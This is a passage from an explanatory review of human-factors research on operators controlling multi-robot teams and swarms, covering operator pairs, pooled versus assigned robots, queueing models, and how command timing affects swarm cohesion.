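Pairs did better on other measures in the experiment. In the mixed version, a simulated commander asked the participants a question in the chat window every 12 to 13 seconds, among a stream of irrelevant messages. Each member of a pair answered 42 percent more questions than a lone operator (p = 0.042), so a pair answered 2.84 times as many in total. This is the only reported result in which two operators did more than twice as well as one.

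Operators working in pairs also found the work easier. They rated mental activity 36 percent lower and time pressure 27 percent lower than lone operators did. Three quarters of the lone operators considered themselves unsuccessful or somewhat unsuccessful, while nearly 69 percent of pair members reported at least satisfactory success.

Whetten and colleagues suspect that workload was lower because each person had fewer robots, since the number per person fell by more than 35 percent in both versions. They conclude that people in pairs had spare capacity, meaning attention that the task gave them no good way to use. The commander's questions didn't count towards the score, so answering more of them doesn't mean the search went better. Answering more would still be a benefit in a real control room, where answering the radio is part of the job.

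When each person controlled fewer robots, the number of mines per person fell by almost half, though the drop in bombs per person was not significant. The researchers also say that performance did not decline, which is a generous reading of these results.

Many pairs in the mixed version divided the work without being told to, with one partner concentrating on mines and the other on bombs. Whetten and colleagues measured specialisation as the difference in how many robots of one type each partner controlled. For mine-sweepers, this score had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of mines the pair found, but for bomb-sniffers its correlation with the number of bombs found was −0.04.

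A correlation of 0.89 is very high, but it comes from only eight pairs that chose their own roles, and the specialisation score can rise with the number of mine-sweepers a pair runs. A pair scores 4 if one partner runs four mine-sweepers and the other runs none, but 1 if one partner runs a single mine-sweeper and the other runs none. The first pair counts as more specialised, but it also has four times as many robots looking for mines, so the correlation may partly reflect the number of robots at work.

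The partner who found more mines found 26.13 on average, nearly as many as people working alone, who found 28. The other partner found 4.38. The second operator therefore contributed little to finding mines, and the main benefit of specialisation may have been to free that person for the bombs.

Some systems assign such roles from the start. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a design for teams of different robots, a main operator manages the robots and clears faults, while science operators study the data and choose what to measure. The science operators do work that the main operator might not have had time for, so comparing their output with one operator's makes less sense.

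### What could operators do with spare capacity?

Operators with spare time could use it to look after their robots better. Whetten and colleagues explored this in a simulation where a robot's performance, measured from 0 to 1, rises steadily while an operator attends to it and falls steadily afterwards. Each robot needs attention for 0.1 of each unit of time and can be left alone for the other 0.9, so by the fan-out formula one operator can handle ten robots.

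The researchers compared one fully occupied operator controlling ten robots to two operators controlling five each. They deducted 20 percent from the pair's result to account for communication between them. The pair still outperformed the lone operator, although both had ten robots in total.

The result follows from the model's equations and depends on their assumptions. Performance rises at a rate of 1 per unit of time, so 0.1 units of attention bring a robot from 0 to 0.1. It then sinks back to 0 before the robot's next turn. Each robot therefore averages 0.05, or 5 percent of its maximum, and the lone operator's ten robots together produce 0.5. By the same equations, a single robot with the operator's full attention would climb to 1 and stay there, producing twice as much as the ten combined.

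An operator with five robots needs to spend only half the time keeping them from getting worse. Any further attention improves them a little in every cycle, until they come close to the maximum. This is probably why the results were similar whether the simulated operators used much or little of their free time. The pair's advantage is so large that a deduction of 20 percent hardly matters, and the pair would still be ahead after one of 50 percent.

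Much of this advantage doesn't require a second person. In the simulations with a single operator, total performance was highest when the operator had 50 percent free time, so the operator with ten robots would have done better by parking five of them.

Real search robots don't usually behave like this. A robot with a good new destination can work at full performance almost immediately and keep going until it gets stuck, so attending to it early helps less. The simulated operators also made no mistakes, lost no time switching between robots, and ran two separate teams that never interfered with each other. Whetten and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits and say the best amount of spare capacity depends on the model.

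The simulation does support a more modest claim, that spare capacity is valuable when extra attention makes each robot work better. There is a faint hint of this in the bomb counts, since lone operators found 1.44 bombs per robot under their control and pairs found 1.63. A benefit would make sense for bomb-sniffers, which needed a person to follow the gradient, but the difference could easily be chance.

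### What coordination costs a pair

Some newer experiments compare only pairs of operators, keeping the task and robots the same and changing how the two people work together. They show how this change affects the pair's output, but without a lone operator for comparison, there is no way to tell whether the second person was worth having.

The clearest measurements come from *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026). Eight pairs of operators worked in a simulated nuclear power plant, with one person flying a drone and the other driving a ground robot with an arm. The drone had to find a radiation source so that the ground robot could close a valve, and then help the ground robot retrieve a rescue dummy. Neither robot could do the job alone. Every pair worked under three conditions: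 side by side with a shared display, apart with a shared display, and side by side with each person seeing only their own robot's camera.

| Measure | Together, shared display | Apart, shared display | Together, separate displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 292.8 | 351.6 | 385.1 |
| Words spoken | 158 | 250 | 299 |
| Delay at handoffs (seconds) | 6.6 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Collisions | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
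| Workload (NASA index) | 38.2 | 57.7 | 42.0 |

With separate displays, the pairs took about 32 percent longer to do the same job than with the shared display, and they spoke almost twice as many words. They did not rate their workload significantly higher, so their ratings would not have revealed most of this loss. The figures apply to directly controlled robots that depend closely on one another. Two operators whose robots search separate buildings would need to talk much less.

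Talking can help operators share control of a swarm, so the power plant result does not mean that they should talk less. In *Sharing the Control of Robot Swarms Among Multiple Human Operators*, Miyauchi, Lopes and Groß (2023) studied 26 pairs who guided a simulated swarm of 20 robots to tasks scattered around an arena. Some pairs could talk, while others could only request robots or send them in reply. The pairs who could talk scored about 8 percent more points (103.35 against 95.73, p = 0.030). The power plant operators probably talked more because they had to replace information that the display no longer gave them.

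The experiment by Miyauchi and colleagues is also the only one of these with a swarm in the strict sense, and it shows a problem that independent robots don't have. Each operator steered a leader, and the other robots flocked behind one of the two leaders. When the two groups moved apart, some robots left them to form a chain that kept the groups in contact. Those robots no longer worked on tasks, and a single group would not have needed the chain.

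Two other experiments found no measurable effect of communication on output. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, pairs scored about the same whether they could talk, see each other's actions on the interface, do both or do neither. Adekoya and colleagues had pairs search for markers in a simulated office and hospital. Pairs found 3.94 markers on average when they worked in the same room and could talk, and 4.22 when they sat in different rooms and couldn't, but the difference was not significant.

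Practice mattered more than communication, as the pairs found an average of 4.89 markers in their second ten-minute trial, up from 3.28 in the first. Because they improved so quickly, a small effect of communication would be hard to detect, and experiments with novices probably overstate the process loss of a crew that has worked together for years.

A second person can also improve a decision. *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study in which each participant drove two simulated robots through a narrow gap for six seconds each, chose the one that responded faster to their commands, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers formed pairs only in the analysis, matching each of the 80 usable participants with every other. When two people disagreed, following the more confident one gave the right answer more often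 than following the better performer. The benefit was smaller when the two differed more in skill.

These pairs never met, so they had no process loss. Each person also appears in 79 of the 3,160 pairs, which makes the very small p-values hard to interpret. The gain came from having two people make the same judgement. That may be a good use of a second operator when deciding whether a damaged room is safe to enter, but it does not get more rooms searched.

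## Should operators share the robots or divide them?

Before two operators start work with 24 robots, they need to know who looks after which. In a shared pool, either operator may attend to any robot, as in a call centre where the next free agent takes the next caller. If the robots are assigned, each operator is responsible for a fixed set of twelve. Air traffic controllers divide their work similarly, with each taking one sector of airspace.

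### The case for each arrangement

The main argument for a pool is that it balances the load. Suppose three of one operator's robots get stuck in the same minute while the other operator's twelve are running normally. If the robots are assigned, all three have to wait for the first operator while the second has nothing to do. In a pool, the second operator takes one of them. Pooling also helps when one operator is slower than the other or has to answer the radio.

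In a pool, both operators also watch every camera picture, so one may spot a victim the other has overlooked. But each operator then watches 24 pictures instead of 12. Suppose an operator with 12 pictures notices 60 percent of the victims who appear. If watching 24 lowers this to 50 percent, and the operators miss victims independently, together they notice 75 percent. If it lowers it to 30 percent, together they notice only 51 percent, less than the 60 percent they would notice by dividing the pictures.

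Operators with assigned robots have fewer machines to follow and know them better. Someone who sent a robot down a corridor ten minutes ago remembers why it is there, while a colleague who takes it over has to work that out first. Responsibility is also clearer, because when operators share the robots, both can see a stuck robot and each assume the other is dealing with it.

If some robots have to work together, that is another reason to assign them as a group. Wang and colleagues point out that an operator who needs a robot under someone else's control has to find that person and coordinate with them. The time this takes varies a lot, and other robots may stand idle in the meantime.

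### A queueing example

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much load balancing is worth in a simplified case. Suppose each operator's robots make 0.8 requests for help per minute on average, and each operator deals with one request per minute on average. Each operator is then busy 80 percent of the time. Write s for the average time a request takes and ρ for the share of time an operator is busy. If every operator has a separate queue, the average wait before help begins is

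s × ρ/(1 − ρ) = 1 × 0.8/0.2 = 4 minutes

Robots wait this long although each operator is free a fifth of the time, because requests bunch together and an operator can't save up a quiet minute for later. If the two operators share one queue, the average wait is

s × ρ²/(1 − ρ²) = 1 × 0.64/0.36 ≈ 1.8 minutes

With separate queues, one operator is idle while a robot waits for the other about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.26). In a shared pool, the idle operator can help that robot, without anyone working faster or harder.

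But sharing can make each request take longer, because the operators have to decide who takes the robot, and whoever takes it may not know what it was doing.

| Arrangement | Time per request (minutes) | Share of time busy | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate queues | 1.00 | 80% | 4.0 |
| Pool, no extra time | 1.00 | 80% | 1.8 |
| Pool, 10% longer | 1.10 | 88% | 3.8 |
| Pool, 15% longer | 1.15 | 92% | 6.3 |

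Adding six seconds to each request removes nearly all of the pool's advantage, and adding nine makes the pool clearly worse than separate queues. The operators' free time falls from 20 percent to 12 percent with six extra seconds and 8 percent with nine, and waits grow very quickly as free time runs out. Pooling still shortens waits when operators are less busy. When each operator receives 0.4 requests per minute, robots wait an average of 40 seconds with separate queues and less than 20 seconds in a pool, even if sharing adds 15 percent to the time each request takes.

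The formulas assume that requests arrive randomly and independently, and that service times follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few very long ones. They also assume that both operators are equally fast and that robots wait as long as necessary. *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014) cites a 1981 proof that under such assumptions a shared queue always has a shorter average wait than separate queues, provided that sharing adds no time. It also cites later work on queues in which sharing doesn't help.

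A fleet of 24 robots breaks these assumptions in several ways. In the formulas, requests arrive at the same rate no matter how many robots are already waiting, but a robot stuck on a desk can't get stuck again. Gao and colleagues therefore allow each robot only one open request in their model.

This changes the example considerably. Suppose each robot needs help on average once every 15 minutes of running, so twelve running robots still make 0.8 requests per minute. The average wait is then about 1.4 minutes with separate queues and 0.7 minutes in a pool. Adding 15 percent to every request raises the pool's wait to about 1.2 minutes, still slightly shorter than with separate queues. The overhead does less harm here because a small fleet can't build up long queues.

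Requests may also depend on each other. The roboticists Kaminka and Elmaliach note that in a tightly coordinated team, one failing robot can make several call for help, and its teammates often must wait until the operator solves the problem. Two operators sharing a pool could then answer separate calls about the same blocked doorway. Real fleets can also produce many requests at once.

In the search experiments, most "requests" for an operator's attention come without an alarm. A victim appears in one of the camera pictures, and if the operator takes too long to notice, the robot drives on and the victim is missed.

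### Two operators with 24 robots

In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (2009), Lewis, Wang and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University compared the two arrangements in the simulated urban search task. Pairs of operators directed 24 robots by setting waypoints. Pairs who divided the robots, twelve to each operator, did marginally better than pairs who shared all 24. The pairs who divided them searched larger regions but found no more victims.

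The queueing example suggests why the pool didn't help. A pool works by using one operator's idle time to help the other, but these operators had hardly any idle time. Earlier experiments had shown that setting waypoints for twelve robots was already at or over the limit of what one person could handle. Settling who would direct which robot left the operators even less time for the search.

The same group then ran a larger experiment, which Lewis and colleagues described in 2011. It again compared assigned robots with a shared pool, but for half of the operator pairs the robots planned their own paths. The group's several papers on this design reach different conclusions about the two arrangements. *Teams for Teams*, from September 2010, called the effects of team organisation "equivocal". A month later, *Teams organization and performance in multi-human/multi-robot teams* reported that the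 effects favoured operators who shared authority over the robots. That conclusion appears to rest on differences among the pooled pairs, not on pooled pairs outperforming pairs with assigned robots.

Automatic path planning had a much clearer effect. Wang and colleagues give the figures for the pooled half of the experiment, with 15 pairs in each condition:

| Measure (average per pair) | Robots plan their own paths | Operators set waypoints |
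|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 15.86 | 12.33 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 730 | 639 |
| Position error of the marks (root mean square) | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Times a victim appeared on camera and went unmarked | 69.7 | 43.1 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim (seconds) | 31.4 | 18.6 |

All five differences were statistically significant. Pairs in both conditions found about the same number of victims per square metre, so those with automatic planning found more victims because their robots covered more ground. Automatic planning also helped pairs with assigned robots, who found 22 percent more victims in an analysis based on the area they explored.

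The last two rows measure situation awareness, and operators who set waypoints did better on these. They took less time to mark a victim after selecting a robot, presumably because they already knew where they had sent it. The missed victims are harder to interpret. Robots that plan their own paths move almost constantly, while many manually controlled robots stood still after reaching their last waypoint. Operators of the self-planning robots may have missed more victims partly because more victims appeared on their cameras.

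Wang and colleagues had expected load balancing to help most with stuck robots, since any free operator could rescue them. But the autonomous robots rarely needed rescuing, so the pool had little work to balance. The robots also didn't report their own difficulties. If they did, the researchers would expect the pool to have a stronger advantage.

The rate of deleted victim marks counts against sharing. Operators who shared robots deleted nearly half of their marks, compared with about 16 percent for operators with assigned robots. Two people watching the same cameras can both mark the same victim, and someone then has to notice the duplicate and delete it.

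### What pooled operators did without instructions

The experimenters didn't tell the pooled pairs how to work together. Some pairs used joint control, in which both partners could direct all 24 robots. Others split the robots between them. Wang and colleagues call the rest mixed. They describe these pairs in one place as alternating between the two strategies and in another as having one partner who led and one who assisted.

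| Condition | Split | Mixed | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots plan their own paths | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Operators set waypoints | 9 | 3 | 3 |

When the operators had to set waypoints, nine of the fifteen pairs divided the shared robots between them. This is probably because waypoints are part of a plan, and two people can't easily carry out one plan for the same robot without talking constantly. Spotting a victim in a picture needs no such plan, and most pairs who mainly had to watch the cameras shared all the robots.

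Pairs with joint control found more victims than pairs who split the robots, and marked them more accurately, but they also missed more of the victims who appeared on camera. Automatic path planning had the same three effects, and eight of the eleven joint pairs had it, compared with three of the twelve split pairs. Based on the averages for the two conditions, this imbalance alone would lead the joint pairs to find about 1.7 more victims.

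Wang and colleagues found that strategy still affected the number of victims per square metre after they accounted for the level of automation (p = 0.042). But only three pairs used joint control with manual waypoints, and the pairs had chosen their own strategies. Pairs who work well together may be more likely to share the robots, and might have found more victims under any arrangement.

### Lower workload, more talking

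Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli (2012), in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, used the same simulator with 24 pairs of people, most of them strangers. Each pair had 24 robots, which half of the pairs shared and the other half divided equally between the partners. The robots planned their own paths, but operators could take over any of their robots and drive it by hand. Operators who shared robots saw all the camera pictures and a label on any robot their partner was driving. Operators who divided them saw their partner's robots on the map but not the pictures from those robots' cameras.

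Every pair searched for 25 minutes under each of three conditions. In the first, the operators worked without help. In the second, the system used a beep and a message to prompt them to move on when they had spent more than 30 seconds on one robot. In the third, the system also switched them to another robot, chosen at random, if they hadn't moved on within five more seconds.

Pooling the robots instead of dividing them made no significant difference to the number of victims found, the area explored, the victims missed or the marking errors. But pooled operators reported lower workload (p = 0.042), mainly because they felt less frustration and made less effort. The partner reporting the heavier workload rated it lower in pooled pairs than in divided ones, while the other partner's rating was about the same. Pooled partners also differed more in how many victims each found. These results suggest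 that the stronger partner took over some of the weaker one's work.

Pooled pairs talked for an average of 178 seconds per session, about 12 percent of the mission, while pairs with assigned robots talked for 53 seconds, less than 4 percent. Talking time varied greatly, and some pairs didn't talk at all. Operators with assigned robots drove them by hand for longer, 1,167 seconds compared with 1,055. Pooled operators seem to have traded nearly two minutes of driving for about two more minutes of conversation, and the search went equally well.

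Talking may have helped the pooled pairs. Those who talked more made fewer marking errors, while pairs with assigned robots showed no such relationship. Gao and colleagues think that pooled partners checked each other's marks. Pooled pairs also deleted more marks than the other pairs (8.3 against 6.0, p = 0.066), which could mean that they corrected more errors or that they made more duplicates.

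This task was very different from the queueing example because each operator spent 70 to 78 percent of the session driving a robot, even though the robots could explore on their own. The researchers report that many operators were unhappy with the routes the robots chose and sent them elsewhere. An operator who is driving a robot is not idle in the usual sense, although a colleague's problem may be a good reason to stop.

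The alerts didn't change the overall number of victims found. After leaving out each pair's first session, when people were still learning, the researchers found weak evidence that the best kind of alert depends on the arrangement (p = 0.087). The two arrangements performed about equally well under their best conditions. Pairs with assigned robots found 22.8 victims without alerts, and pooled pairs found 22.6 with forced switching.

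Pairs with assigned robots marked victims fastest with the gentler alert, which suggested moving on. They took an average of 88 seconds to mark a victim on the map after it appeared on camera, compared with 103 seconds without alerts and 129 with forced switching. The alerts had no significant effect on this time in pairs that shared the robots, perhaps because a free operator could already step in when their partner stayed too long with one robot.

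### When the work is uneven

In this experiment, the victims were split fairly evenly between the two groups of robots, so the pool had little to balance. In their 2014 paper, Gao and colleagues simulated what would happen if the victims were split less evenly. They estimated much of the simulation from the experiment's data and checked that it produced similar numbers of victims found, missed and wrongly marked. The simulation is therefore useful for exploring how backup works, but it is not independent evidence that pools are better.

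The researchers first varied how many of the victims each group of robots found. With assigned robots, an operator whose robots found most of the victims did most of the work, and the other operator couldn't help even when idle. When the operators shared a pool of robots, it made no difference which robots found the victims. But chance produced some uneven splits of the work in the pool, and when victims were evenly distributed, assigned robots kept the workload more balanced.

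In another test, one operator took two to six times as long as normal to handle each victim. The slow operator ended up busy for about three times as long as the partner when each had assigned robots, and about one and a half times as long when they shared a pool. The number of victims found changed little under either arrangement, but the number missed increased more slowly with the shared pool.

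A shared pool of robots also makes it easier for an operator to leave work to a partner. In a third test, one operator sometimes stopped responding for five seconds when idle, and the partner in the pool then handled more of the victims. Assigning robots to each operator split the work more fairly when it arrived evenly, but the pool still coped better with very uneven work. Gao and colleagues conclude that being able to help a partner matters only if the work is unevenly distributed.

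### Sharing tasks in teams of three

A third paper by some of the same researchers, Gao, Cummings and Solovey's *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams* (2016), looks at a different way of sharing. Teams of three operators controlled nine simulated vehicles of three types. When an unknown contact appeared on the map, a scout vehicle had to identify it. A second vehicle then either dropped aid or neutralised a threat.

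In functional teams, each operator had all three vehicles of one type and did one kind of job. In divisional teams, each operator had one vehicle of every type and could deal with any contact. Each vehicle was assigned to one operator in both cases, so this was not a comparison of pooled and assigned robots. But the divisional teams shared the contacts, so their operators still had to work out who was doing what.

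Ten teams tried both structures, once with a new contact every 30 seconds and once with contacts arriving in two bursts. Gao and colleagues report that functional teams were faster overall and when contacts arrived steadily, while divisional teams were faster when contacts came in bursts. The overall difference may be unreliable because the paper's test statistic (F = 1.484) is too small for the significance level reported with it.

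The logs from the divisional teams are more convincing. Divisional teams sent two vehicles to the same contact an average of 16.65 times per mission, although only 16 contacts appeared. Functional teams did so 9.75 times. In divisional teams, two operators also tried to work on the same contact 3.4 times per mission, which never happened in functional teams. In one case, an operator sent vehicles to four contacts that colleagues had already claimed. For a while, all three of that operator's vehicles were idle and a fifth contact had no vehicle.

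The second experiment tested whether a better display could prevent this. Its analysis covered 72 people in 24 divisional teams, who worked with four versions of the interface. The first had no aids. The second turned a contact white and shrank it once someone had sent a vehicle to it. The third listed unclaimed contacts, and the fourth had both aids.

| Measure | No aids | Both aids |
|---|---|---|
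| Average time to complete a contact (seconds) | 292 | 242 |
| Chat messages per mission | 13.75 | 5.00 |
| Workload (NASA index) | 49.8 | 45.9 |

With both aids, teams dealt with a contact about 17 percent faster and sent less than half as many messages. The white icons reduced duplicated work the most, while the list alone hardly reduced it. Operators could see on the map that a colleague had taken a contact, so nobody had to announce it or ask.

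In the queueing example, a display like this would reduce the extra seconds that sharing adds to each request. No functional team used the display, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would make a divisional team better than a functional one. The completion times from the two experiments aren't comparable, because the second used a lower screen resolution and all its manual tasks took longer.

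### Choosing an arrangement

None of these experiments was a good test of the pool's main advantage in output. In the 2009 experiment, both operators had too much to do, and in the later ones, robots rarely needed help and victims were spread fairly evenly. A building with one collapsed wing and one intact wing would be a better test. With assigned robots, the operator responsible for the collapsed wing would soon have far too much to do.

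Many pooled pairs also divided the robots themselves, which made the two arrangements more alike. In the Pittsburgh experiment, 12 of the 30 pooled pairs did this. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, some pooled pairs divided the robots by number or location, and others called out a robot's number whenever they took it over. Comparing pooled robots with assigned ones therefore partly means comparing the operators' way of dividing them with the experimenters'.

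The similar numbers of victims found are not strong evidence that the arrangements are equally good. Gao and colleagues tested only 12 pairs in each arrangement, and the number of victims found varied between pairs with a standard deviation of about four, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of two victims. There isn't much other evidence. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control* (2019) still noted that little research existed on several people supervising several robots.

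Lower workload is a good reason to pool robots on a twelve-hour shift, even if pooling doesn't help operators find more victims in 25 minutes. If operators direct the robots by waypoints, the evidence slightly favours dividing the robots between them. If the robots find their own way and operators mainly watch, sharing has fewer drawbacks, particularly with a display that shows who is dealing with what.

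Operators can also combine sharing and dividing, as some pooled pairs did. Each operator has their own robots but may help the other when idle. They then need time to understand an unfamiliar robot only when they help, instead of with every second robot. About a quarter of the time in the queueing example, one operator was idle while the other had a robot waiting, so there would be plenty of opportunities to help. None of these experiments tested this as a fixed rule.

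The robots in these experiments were largely independent, so they could still work when each operator had twelve of them. Neither arrangement suits a swarm as well, because its halves may keep interacting and one operator's order may affect every robot. In 2009, Lewis and colleagues suggested dividing the people by type of command instead, with a commander who gives orders to the whole team, operators who look after individual robots, and coordinators for robots that depend on each other. With a swarm, this would at least leave only one person giving orders to all the robots at once.

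## How can an operator's commands disrupt a swarm?

Even one operator can command a swarm too often. The robots need time to agree on a response to an order, and a new order that arrives before they have agreed can split the group. Robots that work independently don't have this problem because they don't need to agree on a response.

### How a command spreads

*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) describes a simulated swarm of 40 wheeled robots that follows orders such as "head north". The operator broadcasts the heading to all the robots, but each robot's sense of direction is wrong by a different amount, often by tens of degrees, so at first they drive off in different directions.

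The robots correct differences in heading among themselves. Each robot works out the headings of its neighbours within 4 metres, and every two seconds it changes its heading to the average of its own and theirs. If every robot could see every other, they would agree after one round, but usually they can't, so the correction has to pass from neighbour to neighbour.

A hypothetical example with four robots shows how long this takes. A, B, C and D drive side by side, 2.2 metres apart, so each sees only the robots next to it. The operator orders them to drive straight ahead, and they misread the order by up to 30 degrees. In the table, positive numbers are degrees to the left and negative numbers degrees to the right.

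| Seconds after the order | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | −10 | −30 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | −10 | −20 |
| 4 | 15 | 7 | −7 | −15 |
| 6 | 11 | 5 | −5 | −11 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | −3 | −6 |

While the headings settle, B drifts left and C drifts right. At half a metre per second, the speed in the experiment, the gap between them grows from 2.2 to 3.4 metres in ten seconds. It would stop growing at about 3.8 metres, just within the range at which they can detect each other. If a cohesion rule then draws the robots back to 2.2 metres, the operator can safely send another order of the same kind.

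Now suppose the operator sends the second order after only ten seconds, and the robots misread it by the same angles as before. The gap between B and C starts at 3.4 metres and passes 4 metres within four seconds, so they lose sight of each other. A and B then average only with each other and settle on 15 degrees to the left, while C and D settle on 15 degrees to the right. The flock has split into two pairs that are driving apart, although no robot has broken down or ignored the order.

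Kolling and colleagues warn that frequent changes of direction can fragment a flock unless it regains its cohesion between them. Delays, sensing errors and outside disturbances add to the risk.

A stronger cohesion rule only partly solves the problem. In the swarm that Walker and colleagues built, robots judge a neighbour's heading by watching it move, so a neighbour moving sideways to restore its spacing looks as if it is heading sideways. The operator can therefore switch cohesion on and off. Switching it on early keeps the swarm together but makes its heading less accurate.

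### When waiting helps

Some swarms perform better if the operator waits before giving the next command, a property called neglect benevolence. Its opposite is neglect tolerance, the idea behind the fan-out formula, which assumes that a robot's performance can decline but never improve while the operator is away. A robot with high neglect tolerance loses little performance when left alone.

The effect appears even in a system whose state is a single number. Suppose the number starts at 10, and a first command makes it decay towards 0 at a speed equal to its distance from 0. The operator then wants it to end within 0.1 of 2, and must decide when to send a second command that changes the target from 0 to 2.

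If the operator sends the second command at once, the state starts 8 units from its new target of 2, and this distance shrinks as 8e^(−t). The distance reaches 0.1 when t = ln(8/0.1), or about 4.4 time units. If the operator waits, the state continues towards 0 as 10e^(−t) and comes within 0.1 of 2 when t = ln(10/2.1), or about 1.6 time units. The operator then sends the second command to hold the state there.

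Waiting to send the new command is faster because the state slows down as it approaches its target. When the state is at 3, it moves at speed 3 if its target is 0 but only at speed 1 if its target is 2. The old command, with its target of 0, therefore brings the state to 2 faster than the new command would.

| Second command sent at | State at that moment | Total time to settle near 2 |
|---|---|---|
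| 0 | 10.0 | 4.4 |
| 1.0 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 5.7 |

The operator gains nothing by waiting too long. To get the full benefit, the operator has to act while the state is between 2.1 and 1.9, which lasts only 0.1 time units. Waiting also helps only if the old command moves the state in a useful direction. If the new target were 12 instead of 2, redirecting at once would take 3.0 time units and waiting one unit first would take 5.4.

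*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines the property and proves that it exists for a class of linear dynamical systems. In a linear system, the rate of change is a weighted sum of the current states and the inputs, as in the example. The paper also gives an algorithm for calculating the best time for the operator's input and applies it to a swarm changing its configuration.

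Later descriptions of the proof are broader. Kolling and colleagues describe it as covering linear time-invariant systems, whose rules are linear and don't change over time. Li, Nam and colleagues, in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, describe it as covering all such systems. Even on the broadest reading, the proof shows only that waiting can help. It also doesn't automatically apply to a real flock, where robots gain and lose neighbours as they move, so the weights in the sum keep changing.

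A swarm can also need attention after it has settled. In *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* (2016), Brown, Goodrich and colleagues measured how the heading of a simulated flock drifts when nobody steers it. In their fitted model, the average error reaches 5 degrees after about 23 seconds. An operator who must keep the error within 5 degrees would have to let the flock settle after an order, but return to it before it drifted too far. If the flock takes longer to settle than to drift that far, no timing meets the standard.

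### Delayed commands

Walker and colleagues tested 21 people with their swarm of 40 robots. Operators searched an open area of 100 by 100 metres for 40 targets, using a worksheet that showed roughly how many targets were in each region. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so an operator whose swarm was scattered could drive robots over a target without finding it.

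Each person worked with and without a communication delay. With the delay, every order took 10 seconds to reach the robots, and the operator's picture of the swarm was 10 seconds old. The operator therefore saw no response to an order for 20 seconds.

| Average per mission | No delay | 10-second delay each way |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 |

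All three differences were statistically significant. The connectivity measure is zero when the swarm is split into separate groups and rises as the robots become better connected. With the delay, operators waited to see what an order had done before giving another, and the swarm had more time to settle. Walker and colleagues see this as considerable support for neglect benevolence.

In the experiment, fewer commands went together with a better connected swarm, as the theory predicts, but the operators also found fewer targets. The delay left them working from old information, which could easily outweigh a gain in cohesion. When a display predicted where the robots would be, operators gave almost as few commands (18.86) and found 18.86 targets, not significantly fewer than without the delay. Operators with such a display may therefore lose little by commanding less often, but the experiment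 didn't show a gain.

Kolling and colleagues later summarised the study as showing that operators who gave commands more often performed worse. The 2012 paper doesn't report such a comparison for the number of targets found, and operators found the most targets in the condition where they gave the most commands. A direct test would be to give every operator the same information and make some of them wait a minimum time between commands.

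The operators also differed in how they used the cohesion rule. Walker and colleagues divided the missions into thirds by how often the operator switched it on after a heading order. In the third where operators used it most, the swarms stayed better connected but strayed further from the ordered heading. In the third where they used it least, more orders ended in agreement on a heading (74 percent), but fewer places came within range of six robots at once. The number of targets found didn't differ between the groups. The companion paper, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), also describes two strategies that worked equally well.

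Operators didn't always wait for feedback. With the delay, they sent only 27 percent of the cohesion orders more than 20 seconds after the heading order. They sent the rest before they could have seen whether the robots had agreed on a heading.

### Learning when to intervene

Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing*, tested whether people can find the right moment to give input to a swarm that is changing shape. They compared participants' timing with the calculated optimum. With practice, participants learned to come close to it. Displays showing the robots' progress towards agreement also helped.

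According to Li and colleagues, however, people in that study almost always acted before the best moment. This can be reasonable when someone is unsure of the best moment. In the one-number example, acting 0.6 time units early loses about 2.3 units, while acting 0.6 late loses about 2.8, so it is better to err early there. Other systems could favour erring late.

Nagavalli and colleagues suggested in 2014 that software could calculate the best moment for the operator to give a command. Li and colleagues tested a related aid with 21 people, who planned sequences of behaviours to move ten simulated robots around obstacles. All of them had to decide in advance how long each behaviour should last. Eleven could ask a program to choose the best behaviours for those durations, and the other ten chose the behaviours themselves.

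The two groups completed about the same share of maps, and their robots' paths didn't differ significantly in length. People with access to the program used it for only about a quarter of their sequences. It could take up to 8 seconds to respond, and if the person chose durations that were too short, it sometimes sent the swarm towards the target with an obstacle still in the way. Paths were shorter for people who used the program more, but they chose how often to use it and may have been better at the task anyway. The program also left the hardest part, the timing, to the person.

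### How many robots a command reaches, and for how long

An operator can also disturb a swarm by commanding only part of it. Brown and colleagues describe an operator's influence by its span (how many robots it reaches) and its persistence (how long it lasts). They argue that the two trade off. An operator who can influence every robot at once can turn the group quickly, while one who influences a single robot may have to continue for a long time, or may never turn the group.

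Their evidence comes from simulated swarms with two stable forms, a flock that moves in one direction and a torus in which the robots circle a common centre. The operator could influence them through three kinds of robot:

- A predator repels the others. They run away from it, so it influences each of them only briefly. Controlling a swarm this way took a lot of effort and tended to fragment it.
- A leader attracts the others, and those that come near it stay near it. This worked well for steering a flock and took little effort. But the leader gathered more and more followers, until a torus collapsed into a flock behind it.
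- Stakeholders are ordinary members of the swarm that respond both to the operator and to their neighbours. With enough of them, an operator could steer the group or switch it between forms without taking it over completely.

When stakeholders in a torus moved too quickly towards a new point, they either broke away from the group or turned the whole torus into a flock. An operator may therefore lose the robots that respond if their influence is too weak to move the rest of the swarm, or destroy the formation if it is too strong.

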